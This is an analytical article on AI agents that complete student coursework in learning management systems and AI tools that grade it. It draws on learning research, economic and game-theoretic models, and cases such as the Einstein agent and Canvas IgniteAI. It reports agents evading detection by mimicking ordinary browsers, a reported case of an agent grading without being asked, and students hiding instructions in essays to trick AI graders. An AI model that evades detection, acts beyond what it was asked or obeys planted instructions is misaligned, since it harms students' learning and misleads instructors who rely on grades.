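# When AI agents do the coursework and the grading: what happens to learning and assessment

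## How AI came to be on both sides of an assignment

Since about 2022, students have been able to use artificial intelligence (AI) to write their coursework, and instructors have been able to use it to set and grade that coursework. By 2025, students no longer had to copy and paste, because an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps by itself, could sign in to a course website, read an assignment, do it and submit it. When AI produces the student's work and AI also grades or answers it, the activity becomes an AI-to-AI loop. Critics fear that such loops lead to hollowed-out learning, in which submissions, grades and credits continue while the learning they stand for declines.

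Most of this happens inside a learning management system (LMS), the website where a course keeps its materials, quizzes, discussions, submissions and grades. Half of all students in North America use Canvas, Instructure's LMS, according to the James G. Martin Center's *Agentic AI Comes for Teaching* (2026).

### One assignment, all the way round

Suppose an instructor in an online history course asks the AI agent built into Canvas to draft a short essay assignment for week six. Instructure, in *IgniteAI Agent now available for instructors in the U.S. and Latin America*, gives course pages and discussion prompts as examples of what this agent will write on request. Another tool, which Instructure presented in *IgniteAI in Action* (2025), turns the assignment's details into a rubric, the grid of criteria and ratings that a grader marks against. An instructor who edits these drafts decides what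 the essay should make students practise. If the instructor posts them unread, nobody has made that decision, and this affects the grading too, because the AI grader will mark against the same rubric.

A student can assign the week's work to an agentic browser, a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can click, type and submit for the user, such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (California Virtual Campus, 2025) reports that these agents can usually log in to Canvas with the student's credentials, move through the course, view the materials, and complete and submit quizzes and assignments. *The Case of an AI Agent* (Marcello, 2026) documents an agent that passed as a student in an undergraduate course with no live meetings. The student can step in at almost any point, even if only to read an essay before the agent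 submits it. A student who never does gets no practice, and the instructor learns nothing about the student from the essay.

An AI grader is a language model or agent that assigns marks or writes feedback on student work. In Canvas, the instructor opens the essay, clicks Auto-Evaluate, and gets a suggested rating and comment for each criterion in the rubric. Instructure, in *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader*, tells instructors that they must review and approve all of these suggestions before they click a second button to submit them. The company also warns that the tool does not verify factual claims or judge whether cited sources are credible. Canvas is designed to keep a person involved, but clicking a button is much faster than reading an essay. An instructor who submits the suggestions without reading the essay learns nothing about the student and won't catch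 an invented source.

The marks and comments then appear on the student's grades page under an "AI-Assisted" label. An agent that could open the assignment can also open this page, read a comment about a weak conclusion, and write a stronger one next time. The essays may well improve over the term even though a student who never reads the comments will not.

AI is already used for every step, but a course in which it handles all of them unsupervised is harder to document. The closest to a first-hand account comes from an anonymous teaching assistant whom Nolan (2025) interviewed for *‘It’s just bots talking to bots’*. The assistant, who was also a full-time student with a job, had 70 to 90 papers to grade, gave ChatGPT the rubric and a sample of a good paper, and edited its output. The assistant estimated that 20 to 30 percent of the students were blatantly using AI to write. ChatGPT gave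 high marks to one paper that the assistant thought was obviously machine-written. This is one person's impression, and the assistant did review the output, but AI was used for both writing and grading.

Price may slow the spread of the built-in tools. Free access to Canvas's premium AI features ended for U.S. institutions on July 31, 2026. The Stevens Institute of Technology reports in *Canvas IgniteAI* that it took the basic tier, whose listed features include question drafting but not grading. Staff can still use ChatGPT without the built-in tools, as the teaching assistant did.

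### What an agent changes

Students could already cheat with a chatbot by copying the assignment into it and copying the answer out. This gave them little contact with the course, but they at least had the question in front of them. In the MLA Newsletter's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025), Anna Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin in California, explained that agents are worse because the student no longer needs to know what the assignment was about.

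The technical change behind this is small. Norman explained in *perplexity comet and online quizzes* (2025) that an AI company's server previously had to fetch a quiz page from outside, and the login screen blocked it. An assistant that runs inside the browser uses the page the student already has open, so the login no longer blocks it.

Agents are hard to spot because they act through the student's own account. The California Virtual Campus reported that they also mask their identity by mimicking an ordinary browser such as Chrome. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* describes their activity as currently undetectable in the university's LMS or any other. Instructors of online courses have often treated page views and discussion posts as signs that a student is taking part, but an agent leaves the same traces.

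### Practice and evidence

Instructors set coursework for two purposes. It gives students practice, and it gives instructors evidence of what a student knows. Mike Sharples, an educational technologist at the Open University in Britain, names both in explaining why essays have lasted since the early nineteenth century. They assess depth of understanding, and they train students to express an argument. (They are also easy to set, Sharples (2022) adds in *Automated Essay Writing*.)

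The argument for practice is that students learn through effort. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology committee wrote in 2026 that "knowledge is built through cognitive friction", in a passage reproduced by MIT News, and gave the example of untangling a proof with a study group. The committee also concluded that AI can already give reasonable answers to almost any written assignment in MIT's undergraduate curriculum, Higher Ed Dive reported. Students there can therefore nearly always avoid that effort if they want to.

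Much depends on whether a student uses AI for delegation or tutoring. Delegation means having AI do one's work, whether as a student or an instructor. Tutoring means having AI explain, question or give feedback while the student still does the work. An assignment provides both practice and evidence of learning, and delegation can damage one without damaging the other. A strong writer who hands a single essay to an agent loses little practice, but the grade on that essay is worthless as evidence. A student who writes their own essay and receives a careless AI grade still gets the practice, and only the grade and feedback are flawed.

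Validity is the degree to which a grade or other result supports the conclusion drawn from it about what a student can do. A B on the history essay is meant to show that the student can build an argument from sources. If an agent wrote the essay, the B may be accurate for the essay but provide no evidence of what the student can do. Better grading, by humans or machines, cannot fix this because the student didn't write the essay.

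For the same reason, researchers who want to know what students have learned cannot simply look at homework grades. They need an unaided test, which students take without AI. The test is usually also proctored, or supervised, because otherwise nobody can be sure it was unaided. Princeton let students sit exams unsupervised on their word of honour for 133 years. In May 2026, its faculty voted to require proctoring at all in-person exams, as Hendrick recounts in *The Death of the University Degree*.

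Studies use different tests, so they often report their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. If four students score 60, 60, 80 and 80, the average is 70, every score lies 10 points from it, and the standard deviation is 10. If the average then drops to 65, scores have fallen by 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 SD. On another test, marked out of 20 and with a standard deviation of 2, a one-point fall is also 0.5 SD, so the two falls are equally large relative to the spread. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, ran a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. In the class of four, that would be 3.7 points. In a large class with a bell-shaped spread of scores, it would move a student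 from the middle of the class to ahead of only about 36 percent of the original class.

### From forecast to complaint

The idea of the loop is older than ChatGPT. Sharples (2022) described it in a Twitter thread in May 2022 and, within days, in a fuller article on a London School of Economics blog. For the article, Sharples gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, the opening words of an essay criticising the theory of "learning styles". GPT-3 wrote the rest, with headings and a reference. Sharples then added a line announcing a short assessment of the essay, and GPT-3 wrote the assessment. It praised the essay for supporting its argument with evidence from research, but didn't point out that GPT-3 had made up both the research and the journal issue cited for it.

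From this, Sharples predicted that students would use AI to write assignments and teachers would use AI to assess them, with the result that "Nobody learns, nobody gains." The version published in a journal that August put the prediction in the present tense and cited research on automated essay scoring. Sharples proposed that teachers stop setting work that machines can answer. Students might instead criticise AI-written essays and write better ones, or report on their own research project and then respond in writing to the teacher's feedback. Sharples expected detection software to lead only to a futile arms race.

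The demonstration was thin evidence. It consisted of one essay and one review, and a reader who tried the same prompt got a single paragraph, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. It showed that one program could both write an essay and review it. Sharples's claim that "nobody learns" was a prediction, since the test involved no students. The blind spot was real, though, and it has lasted. Canvas's 2026 grading instructions include a warning about the same problem with cited sources.

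Two years later, a British university lecturer writing on the *London Review of Books* blog under the pseudonym Mark Papers added the setting of work to the loop. In *Closed Loops*, Papers imagined AI-generated syllabuses leading to AI-generated essays and then to AI-generated feedback, "a perfect closed loop". Papers also gave a motive that Sharples had left out, universities' wish to automate and save on teaching costs.

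By 2025 people were reporting that they had seen the loop. Rob Anthony, who teaches at Hult International Business School, told Nolan about "a lot of just bots talking to bots." He said a colleague who grades with AI saw no reason to waste time reading work that students had used AI to write. Anthony himself had come to think that AI was helping students more than it hurt them. That year GPTZero, a company known for detecting AI-written text, began selling an AI grading assistant. In *The Dangers of using AI to Grade*, Watkins took this as Sharples's forecast come true.

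### The Modern Language Association's statement

The Modern Language Association (MLA), the professional body for teachers and scholars of language and literature, gave the loop its most formal description in October 2025. Members of its AI task force had watched agentic browsers complete assignments in learning management systems, and the releases of Comet and Atlas had alarmed teachers who otherwise disagreed about AI. The statement has a passage, which Downes (2025) quotes, about where matters could lead if no one acts: AI generates the assignment with the help of the LMS, an agent submits AI-generated content for the student, and "AI-driven metrics evaluate the work." On the AI features that vendors had been adding to these systems, the MLA saw "no compelling evidence that any of it is for the better", in words that appear in 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your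 Homework?*

The MLA made two requests, both reprinted in Academic Freedom on the Line's *AI is an Academic Freedom Issue*. It wanted faculty involved at every level in choosing, buying and introducing teaching software. It also called on lawmakers, LMS vendors and the makers of agentic browsers to cooperate so that institutions can block agents when they need to, since colleges may lack the technical means to do it alone. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills suggested that AI companies could help by instructing their agents not to complete work inside a student's account, or by labelling the agents so that websites can recognise and refuse them.

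Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, read the same passage more hopefully. He argued that if machines do all the routine work, only the person's contribution differs from one run of the loop to the next, so it would make a good basis for grading. This works if students contribute something the instructor can see, but a student who only gives an instruction to do this week's assignments leaves the instructor nothing to grade.

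Matthew Kirschenbaum, an English professor at the University of Virginia who served on the task force with Mills, thinks the problem began before AI agents. He told 404 Media, for an article about a student agent called Einstein, that universities had come to treat education as an exchange of tuition for a credential, and that software can now complete that transaction on a student's behalf. If he is right, blocking agents would not fix the underlying problem.

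The October statement dealt mostly with students' agents and the companies behind them. In 2026 the association turned to instructors' use of AI. It opposed AI as a primary means of assessing student writing, ruled it out as the sole means of grading essays, and said colleges should not use it to justify larger classes (MLA, 2026). The task force hoped to prevent what it called the "dead classroom", according to the MLA's *The Making of….Statement on AI and Assessment* (2026).

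### The claim in three parts

Unlike most of the research, forecasts, complaints and product manuals cover both sides of an assignment. They show that a loop in which AI both completes and grades the work is possible, but not how often it occurs or how it affects students. Answering those questions requires breaking the fear of this loop into claims that evidence could support or undermine.

1. Students learn less. This concerns practice, and the test is whether students who delegate do worse on unaided tests than similar students who did the work.
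2. Grades tell less. This concerns evidence, and either side can cause it: the student by submitting work that someone or something else did, the instructor by relying on a grader that misjudges it. The sign to look for is coursework grades that no longer match what students can do under supervision.
3. AI on one side encourages AI on the other. Only this part needs evidence about students and instructors together.

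The third claim has two versions, which people tend to confuse. In the first, students and instructors react to each other. Anthony's colleague delegates to AI because students did, and Watkins expects students to react in turn by hiding instructions in their essays to trick AI graders into giving high marks. The second comes from David Ross, who coined the phrase "classroom AI doom loop" in a 2025 essay. In the passage that Belshaw quotes in *The Classroom AI Doom Loop*, students and teachers are all busy and stressed, all dislike homework, and turn to AI separately for much the same reasons. If each side is reacting to the other, a college instructor who goes back to reading every essay should see students delegate less. If both are responding to overwork, students will delegate as much as before, despite the instructor's extra work.

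## Theory: why delegation could empty both learning and grades

### Why practice works

People can do well during practice and still learn little from it. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed decades of research on this in *Learning Versus Performance*. They define learning as relatively permanent changes that a person can draw on later and in new settings, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or right after it. In one experiment they describe, people practised tracking a target with a joystick, some of them with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better throughout training, but six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched.

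Something similar happens with reading. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 120 undergraduates two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student read one of the passages twice. They read the other once and then wrote down everything they could remember of it, without any feedback. Different groups then took a final test after different delays, and recalled these shares of each passage:

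| Time until final test | Read twice | Read once, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Anyone who tested these students only after five minutes would have recommended rereading.

In a second experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, one group spent four sessions reading a passage, and read it about 14 times. Another group read it three or four times in a single session, then spent three sessions recalling it. A week later, the rereaders remembered 40 percent of the passage and the recall group remembered 61 percent. Yet at the end of practice, the rereaders had been more confident that they would remember it. This is a reason to doubt students' feeling that they have learned a lot from reading an agent's essay.

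The benefit of recall is well established. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a pooled analysis of 61 studies that found a benefit of 0.50 SD over restudying. Another pooled analysis found a gain of 0.40 SD on tasks that required people to apply their learning in new ways, though this doesn't happen with every kind of material. Why recall helps is less clear. *Retrieval practice transfer effects for multielement event triplets* describes one proposal, that recall enriches the memory and adds routes for finding it again.

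Producing an answer also helps. People who see "hot" and have to supply its opposite remember "cold" better than people who read the two words together. Soderstrom and Bjork report that even wrong guesses can improve memory for the right answer. But feedback can reverse the usual advantage of harder recall, according to *Feedback at Test Can Reverse the Retrieval-Effort Effect*.

None of these experiments involved AI or a graded essay, and they provide no evidence about instructors. They probably understate what a student loses by delegating everything, since even the students who only reread the passage had to read it. But a student who delegates the homework can still get the practice later by studying hard for the exam.

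### A model of the student's effort

Whether students make the effort depends partly on what they get for it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, turn this into a model. A student divides effort between research (reading and searching), written r, and writing, written w. Both produce knowledge, K. The quality of the essay, Q, depends on the writing and on what the student knows. The full model has a separate weight for each of these links, but the logic is easiest to follow with every weight set to 1, as Contractor and Reyes do for an illustrative graph:

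- K = r + w
- Q = w + K
- The student's payoff = K + Q − (r² + w²) ÷ 2

Because the effort terms in the cost are squared, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives a payoff of 2r + 3w, minus the cost. One more unit of research is worth 2 to the student, and one more unit of writing is worth 3. The student adds each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it is worth, at r = 2 and w = 3. Knowledge is then 5, and the essay's quality is 8.

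Now suppose AI works as a tutor and doubles the knowledge that each unit of research produces. Research is then worth 4 per unit, so the student does twice as much of it and gets twice as much from each unit, which raises knowledge to 11.

If AI writes the essay instead, the student's work no longer affects the essay's quality. The student now makes an effort only because they value knowledge for itself, so each kind of effort is worth just 1. They still read a little and take some notes, but their knowledge drops to 2.

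| What AI does | Research | Writing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tutors | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Writes the essay | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tutors and writes the essay | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, a tutor that doubles the return to research only brings the student back to where they would have been without AI. When the student delegates the essay, it no longer motivates any work, and with less research to do, the student also gets less out of the tutor.

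A student will delegate even when the AI essay is worse than their own, because delegating saves so much effort. With these numbers, the student's own essay would have a quality of 8, but they will delegate if the AI essay reaches 5.5. If they also have something better to do with the time, they will accept an even worse essay. A good tutor makes the student less willing to delegate. When the tutor doubles the return to research, the AI essay has to reach 10 before the student will delegate.

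Contractor and Reyes built the model to interpret their own experiment, in which AI access raised test scores on average but the gains faded for students who had AI write for them. That experiment is therefore not an independent test of the model. The model also treats delegation as all or nothing, but students often have AI write only some paragraphs.

It also has no instructor, but adding one is simple. Suppose an AI grader gives good and bad essays such similar marks that each unit of quality earns the student half as much as before. A student who still writes the essay now chooses r = 1.5 and w = 2, and ends up with knowledge of 3.5 rather than 5. That student will also settle for an AI essay of quality 4.25. So careless grading could reduce learning even if students don't delegate, and could also make delegation more tempting.

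### How much a pass is worth

Grades can lose their meaning even if nobody learns any less. In an example with invented figures, 600 of the 1,000 students in a course know the material. When students do their own homework, 90 percent of those who know the material pass, and so do 30 percent of those who don't. That makes 540 passes from the first group and 120 from the second. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a pass therefore raises the instructor's estimate that a student knows the material from 60 percent to 82 percent (540 of 660).

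Now suppose 80 percent of both groups use an agent that passes 95 percent of the time. Among the students who know the material, 456 pass with the agent and 108 on their own. Among those who don't, 304 pass with the agent and 24 on their own. Of the 892 students who pass, 564 know the material. That is 63 percent, barely above the 60 percent of the whole class who know it.

It also matters who delegates:

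| Who delegates | Share who pass | Chance that a student who passes knows the material | Chance that a student who fails knows the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66% | 82% | 18% |
| 80% of both groups | 89% | 63% | 33% |
| Everyone who doesn't know it, nobody else | 92% | 59% | 75% |
| Everyone who knows it, nobody else | 69% | 83% | 10% |

If only the students who don't know the material delegate, a pass is slight evidence that a student doesn't know it, and a fail is evidence that they do. This is because most of those who fail are students who did their own work, know the material and had a bad day. If only the strong students delegate, grades are about as informative as before. Weak students may not be the ones who delegate most. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the few students who used AI purely to do the work had started with higher test scores than those who used it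 for explanations.

The pass rate rises in every case. A dean who looks only at pass rates would think that the course was improving.

Would better grading help? Suppose the grader is perfect, so that when students write their own work, everyone who knows the material passes and everyone else fails. The agent's work is good, so the grader correctly passes all of it. With 80 percent of both groups delegating, all 600 students who know the material pass, and so do 320 of the 400 who don't. The chance that a passing student knows the material is now 65 percent. Perfect grading has added two points. The agent produces the same work for both kinds of student, so nothing that any grader could find in it would separate them. The information was never in the essay. (A student who corrects the agent's draft does put some back.)

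A perfect AI detector would do only a little better. The instructor could set aside the 800 delegated assignments, and the other 200 would be as informative as they used to be, but the instructor would still know nothing about the 800 students. *What Does the Credential Still Certify?* (Yao, 2026) adds that detecting AI use doesn't establish that there is a problem. One student might ask AI to criticise a draft, while another has it choose the topic, find the evidence and write the prose. Detecting AI in both essays doesn't show whether either student can do what the course was meant to teach.

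Yao therefore wants universities to begin with the ability they certify and then decide what students may delegate. A policy should state what students should learn, what AI may do, what evidence will show that students have learned the material, and what protects them from unfair treatment. In a first programming course, for example, students might trace and debug short programs with little or no AI, and then use AI on larger projects if they can explain and test the result. Yao calls this approach "cognitive stewardship", and its firm limit is that no credential can certify an ability that students were free to delegate entirely.

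Few universities seem to have worked this out. Yao examined public guidance from 30 universities in five English-speaking countries and found it clearer about which uses of AI were allowed than about what evidence of learning would remain. The finding is plausible but tentative, because four language models scored the policies and Yao had no independent human scores to compare with theirs.

### When each side reacts to the other

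Students and instructors could end up in an AI-to-AI loop even if neither wants one. A game with invented scores illustrates how. The student scores 1 for doing work that a person reads, −2 for doing work that AI grades, and 0 for delegating. The instructor scores 2 for reading a student's own work, −3 for reading an agent's work, and 0 for leaving the grading to AI. Each cell gives the student's score and then the instructor's.

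| | Instructor reads | Instructor uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Student does the work | 1, 2 | −2, 0 |
| Student delegates | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

An outcome is stable if neither player can do better by switching alone. This game has two stable outcomes, one where the student works and the instructor reads, and one where both use AI. Both players prefer the first. But once both use AI, the student's payoff drops to −2 if only the student starts working, and the instructor's drops to −3 if only the instructor starts reading, so neither has a reason to switch first.

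Which outcome the student and instructor reach depends on what they expect of each other. If p is the chance that a person will read the essay, working earns the student p − 2(1 − p) on average, which beats delegating only if p is above two-thirds. By the same reasoning, the instructor will read only if the chance that the student did the work is above 60 percent. Suspicion alone can therefore start the loop. A student who sees Canvas's "AI-Assisted" label might reasonably guess that nobody read the essay, even if the instructor did.

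In this version, an instructor can break the loop by convincing students that a person will read their work. That stops working if delegating also raises the grade enough. With a bonus of 2 for delegating, the student gets 2 whatever the instructor does, but at most 1 from working. The student therefore always delegates, the instructor always uses AI, and the loop is the only possible outcome. Any bonus above 1 has the same effect. A student who doesn't know the material, and whose chance of passing rises from 30 to 95 percent with an agent, might well see a bonus that large.

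Overwork can also lead students to delegate. If a student is so busy that doing the work is worth −1 to them even when a person reads it, they will delegate no matter who grades it. This is close to David Ross's "doom loop", and a lighter workload might break it.

Unlike the memory experiments and the effort model, the game covers both doing the assignment and grading it. But I chose the game's scores, and different scores could have made the loop impossible.

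 Its use is to show that a loop needs no bad intentions, and that the remedy depends on what is driving it.

### Replies to the argument

AI tutoring might make up for the learning that students lose by delegating. This is possible under the effort model, and the average student with AI access did learn more in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. Some people hope for far larger gains. The preprint of *The Agentic Professor* invokes the "2 sigma" argument of the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that students with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations above those in an ordinary class. Human tutoring programmes have generally achieved much less. Contractor and Reyes cite a pooled estimate of 0.29 standard deviations.

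This reply is weakest on study time. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes in a room with little else to do. At home, students can use AI to finish early, and the two economists don't claim that widespread use will raise learning overall. They also cite a study of Chinese secondary schools in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among students who finished their homework fastest. The reply would look much stronger if unaided test scores rose in ordinary courses where students used whatever AI they liked and chose their own hours. Falling scores would count against it. Even rising scores wouldn't make homework grades a reliable measure of learning if students kept submitting essays written by agents.

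Agents can reduce learning even if, as a more cynical reply holds, many students only ever wanted the degree. Students who care only about grades used to learn anyway, because they had to read and write to get the grades. In the effort model, a student who places no value on knowledge still ends up with 3 units of it when they have to write the essay, but with none when AI writes it. Employers would also learn nothing from the degree, because it is informative only if it is harder to earn without the relevant abilities, and an agent that passes courses for everyone removes that difference.

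Required courses outside a student's main subject would be a good place to check whether students learned much from the old assignments, since many take these courses only for the credit. If students in them do as well on unaided tests as they did before agents arrived, the cynics are right that there was little learning to lose. Lower scores would mean that even reluctant students had been learning from the assignments.

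Others hope instructors will spend the time they save on their students. In EDUCAUSE Review's *The Agentic Professor* (2026), Peter Cornillon and Xavier Prochaska imagine an AI instructor that works with a student across courses and years, offering individual help that no professor could give to everyone. They think colleges could use the opportunity to reinvest in mentoring and community, but that adopting such systems only for efficiency could further weaken an already fragile shared intellectual life. Commenting on the article, Downes (2026) thought something like this was probably achievable but wondered whether learners wanted it. In another EDUCAUSE Review article, *the role of faculty in the university of the future*, professors step in where an AI teaching assistant has failed and use class time to have students apply what they know.

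This could work. An instructor who lets AI mark the essays but then talks to each student about theirs gives students a reason to write the essays themselves, and finds out what they know. AI grading wouldn't lead to a loop in that course. The instructor loses whatever they would have noticed while reading, which is why Campus Technology's *AI Can Save Educators Time. Here's What It Shouldn't Take Away* (2026) counts the insight and human contact that AI preserves as part of its value, along with the work it saves. The main doubt is whether instructors will get to keep the time. Records of class sizes and of how instructors spend their weeks would help settle this. The hope is justified if instructors who adopt AI grading see more of their students, but not if their colleges give them more students instead.

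The most ambitious reply is that delegating well is something to learn. *Agentivism* (Yan and Gašević, 2026) proposes a theory of learning based on this idea, in which students learn with AI when they choose carefully what to delegate, check what comes back, rework it until they understand it, and can later manage with less help. A student might have AI draft an argument, then look up its sources, rewrite the weak parts and explain the result a week later without the draft. A student who tells an agent to do this week's assignments has done none of this. The theory is therefore a poor defence of the AI-to-AI loop, and its criterion for learning is close to passing an unaided test.

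Yan and Gašević make testable predictions. Students who substantially rework AI material should later understand it better than students who lightly edit it. Having to check and justify AI's suggestions should improve later work, even though it is less convenient. Frequent, effortless delegation should leave people worse at judging their own competence. If students who accepted AI drafts unchanged later did just as well without AI as students who reworked them, that would seriously weaken Agentivism. If they also did as well as students who had written everything themselves, that would seriously weaken the case against delegation too.

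One could still ask why anyone should have to work without an agent that is always available. Yao warns against answering that AI makes mistakes, because it may stop making them. A course could instead teach and certify the supervision of AI, testing whether students can compare its answers, verify its sources and find its errors. Argument alone can't settle whether people can do this well without first learning the subject by doing the work themselves. An experiment could train one group to do the work and another only to supervise an agent, then give both groups an agent's work with errors planted in it. If the second group caught as many errors as the first, much of the old practice of having students do the work themselves would be hard to defend.

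## Demonstrations of agents taking and running courses

### From a toy to a free browser

The theory assumes that an agent can complete a course. In April 2024 David Wiley, a longtime advocate of free course materials, tested a simple version of such an agent. In *An “AI Student Agent” Takes an Asynchronous Online Course* (2024), Wiley describes connecting GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to Open Interpreter, a free program that lets a language model control a computer's mouse and keyboard.

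Wiley's agent was a "toy version", and despite the title, Wiley did not report a finished course or a grade. Wiley estimated that running the agent through one class would cost well over $100. A smaller model running on a laptop cost almost nothing but was slower and less accurate. Wiley based most of the argument on what existing software could do. Language models could already write essays and pass hard exams, other software could already click and type, and two people could probably combine them in a weekend. Wiley thought working student agents would very likely exist by the fall of 2025.

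By August 2025 Wiley was demonstrating OpenAI's agent, which logged in to Canvas, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment, according to the University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*. Perplexity then made Comet free for students, ending a price barrier that had lasted about a year and a half. Mills tried Comet in a free Canvas account with no link to a college or to any student's data, and it "jumped right into completing quizzes". Instructors often set such quizzes purely as practice, as McMaster University points out, so a student who hands them to an agent can look well prepared until the supervised exam.

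Tim Mousel, who helped start a group of instructors looking for coursework that is harder for agents, makes a larger claim. Some months before Mills's test, he posted a video that he describes as showing an agent completing a course in Canvas. The University of Missouri System describes his work more narrowly, saying the agent can log in, find the assignments that are due and complete them. An agent that can do this might still not complete a whole course, because it could get through this week's quiz and essay but fail a group project in week ten.

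These demonstrations are all recordings or first-hand accounts by educators who were already worried about agents and who chose the tool, the course and the task. They are enough to show that an agent can do the work, but they are a poor measure of reliability because failed attempts are less likely to be shared. Mills, an experienced teacher, also suspects that an agent could complete much of the online writing course Mills teaches, even though its students choose topics, write about personal experience and submit their work in stages. That guess would be easy to test.

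Others have since turned from demonstrating the problem to considering how teachers should respond. *AI Agents Can Now Navigate and Complete LMS Tasks* (Hadjisolomou and El-Haddad, 2026) treats agents as a threat to the validity of assessment and calls for new ways of teaching. Mills had already listed Stavros Hadjisolomou among the educators who tried to draw attention to agents in 2025.

The University of Missouri System repeats a report that Comet, used by an instructor, logged in to Canvas and began grading and writing feedback without being asked. This is plausible, because an agentic browser in an instructor's account can press any button the instructor can. But the university gives no name, course or date, and it introduces the story with "is said to have". The story is hearsay until someone who was there explains what they typed. The instructor may have made a vague request for help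 with the course.

### Einstein

In the last week of February 2026, Advait Paliwal, a 22-year-old who had dropped out of a computer science master's programme at Brown University, began selling a student agent named Einstein through the company Companion. Its website promised that Einstein would log in to Canvas every day, watch lectures, write papers, take part in discussions and submit homework, according to an Inside Higher Ed passage reprinted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). Students would link their Canvas account once, during setup, and the agent would then use "his own virtual computer with a browser". The quotation is from the product's FAQ, which NeuroDojo's *Artificial intelligence agent takes your class for you* (2026) copied on February 23 with the name removed to avoid promoting it.

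Paliwal defended the product by comparing students to horses, which became freer once cars replaced carriages. He told 404 Media that he had tried to change the university from inside as a teaching assistant, but politics had got in the way. He said the only way left to make institutions evolve was "to bring reality to their face". He also said he valued learning and objected to "credentialism", according to Academica's *Agentic AI tool sparks debate on the creation of higher ed models*.

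University staff reacted with alarm, though several thought Einstein was only an unusually explicit version of what students could already get. In Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026), David Hitchcock, a historian at Canterbury Christ Church University, called it the most thorough "automated contract cheating engine" so far. Contract cheating normally means paying another person to do the work. Damien Williams, who teaches philosophy and data science at the University of North Carolina, was more worried about passwords, because a student's Canvas login often also gives access to their email and financial aid records.

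Mills argued that if employers stop trusting online courses, students who would never buy such a thing will lose the value of work they really did. Many people can study only online because they work full time or are raising families.

The company softened its advertising within days. Times Higher Education found that the company had removed references to completing essays and replaced a promise to "knock out assignments" overnight with one to prepare flashcards and study plans. Paliwal took the site down on February 26.

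Accounts differ on who forced Paliwal to. He told Times Higher Education that he had received a legal demand from CMG Worldwide, which licenses Albert Einstein's name on behalf of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. According to a note that Inside Higher Ed added to its article, he named Instructure as the sender. The first account has better support, because CMG told Times Higher Education that the use of the name broke trademark and publicity law. Both companies may have written to him. CMG's complaint was about the name, so it would not apply to the same agent under a different name.

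Nobody in this coverage describes a course that Einstein finished. Watkins, in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, couldn't tell whether it was a hoax, a failed launch or theatre. Michelle Kassorla, who experimented with it, found signs that it was a hastily built wrapper around OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers. Nicholas Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University, also wondered whether Einstein was real, but told The Tulane Hullabaloo that if such software didn't exist yet, it would in six months.

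Watkins also doubts Paliwal's motives. Paliwal had recently launched several other attention-seeking apps, and Watkins argues that someone who wanted to provoke universities would not have rushed to rename the product a personal tutor, but acknowledges that this may be wrong. The inference is fair, though someone who sincerely wanted to provoke universities might also have backed down.

Einstein is weaker evidence of what agents can do than Mills's few minutes with Comet, but it is better evidence about the market. If Kassorla is right, one young developer needed very little time to build a website around a free AI agent and offer it to students.

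### The agent on the instructor's side

Instructure opened IgniteAI Agent to instructors in the United States and Latin America on March 11, 2026, two weeks after Einstein disappeared, and announced the launch the next day. Administrators had been able to use it since early that year, so it was not a reply to Einstein.

A student's agentic browser looks at the page and clicks, while IgniteAI Agent sends commands directly to Canvas. According to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*, it uses more than 500 of Canvas's programming interfaces. It can change due dates, build pages, create assignments and write to students.

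Daniel Guillo, an Instructure engineer who also teaches calculus, demonstrates the company's agent in the *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video*. He first gave the agent a transcript of his recorded lectures and got back a written lesson that he judged about 90 percent good. He then directed it to a course outline and asked for an assignment for each of the eleven sections in one chapter. The agent wrote all eleven and filed them in the right place.

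Guillo then asked the agent which students had scored under 70 percent on an assignment. The agent found them, wrote an easier version with more explanation, assigned it only to those students, and drafted a message telling them about it. The message went out under Guillo's name, and any replies would go to him.

This could be very good teaching, because few instructors with a large class have time to write a second assignment for the students who failed the first. But a struggling student may also get a kind note and a tailored exercise from a teacher who has barely looked at either, and the student would have no sure way of knowing. Zach Pendleton, Instructure's chief architect, said that the agent does not label what it writes, because institutions disagree about whether it should. Some institutions have added their own standard footer.

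The main safeguard is that the agent asks permission before every action. Guillo found this tiresome ("approve, approve, approve, approve"), and the company is working on a way to approve a whole batch at once. An instructor who has to approve eleven assignments separately might read each one, but with batch approval they will probably read only the plan.

Published accounts contradict each other on whether the agent grades. The James G. Martin Center lists grading among the tasks that professors can delegate to it, while AI Productivity's article is titled *Canvas Launches IgniteAI Agent for Faculty, Deliberately Blocks AI Grading*. Instructure states that the agent will not grade student work or change marks in the Gradebook, and that it chose these limits on purpose.

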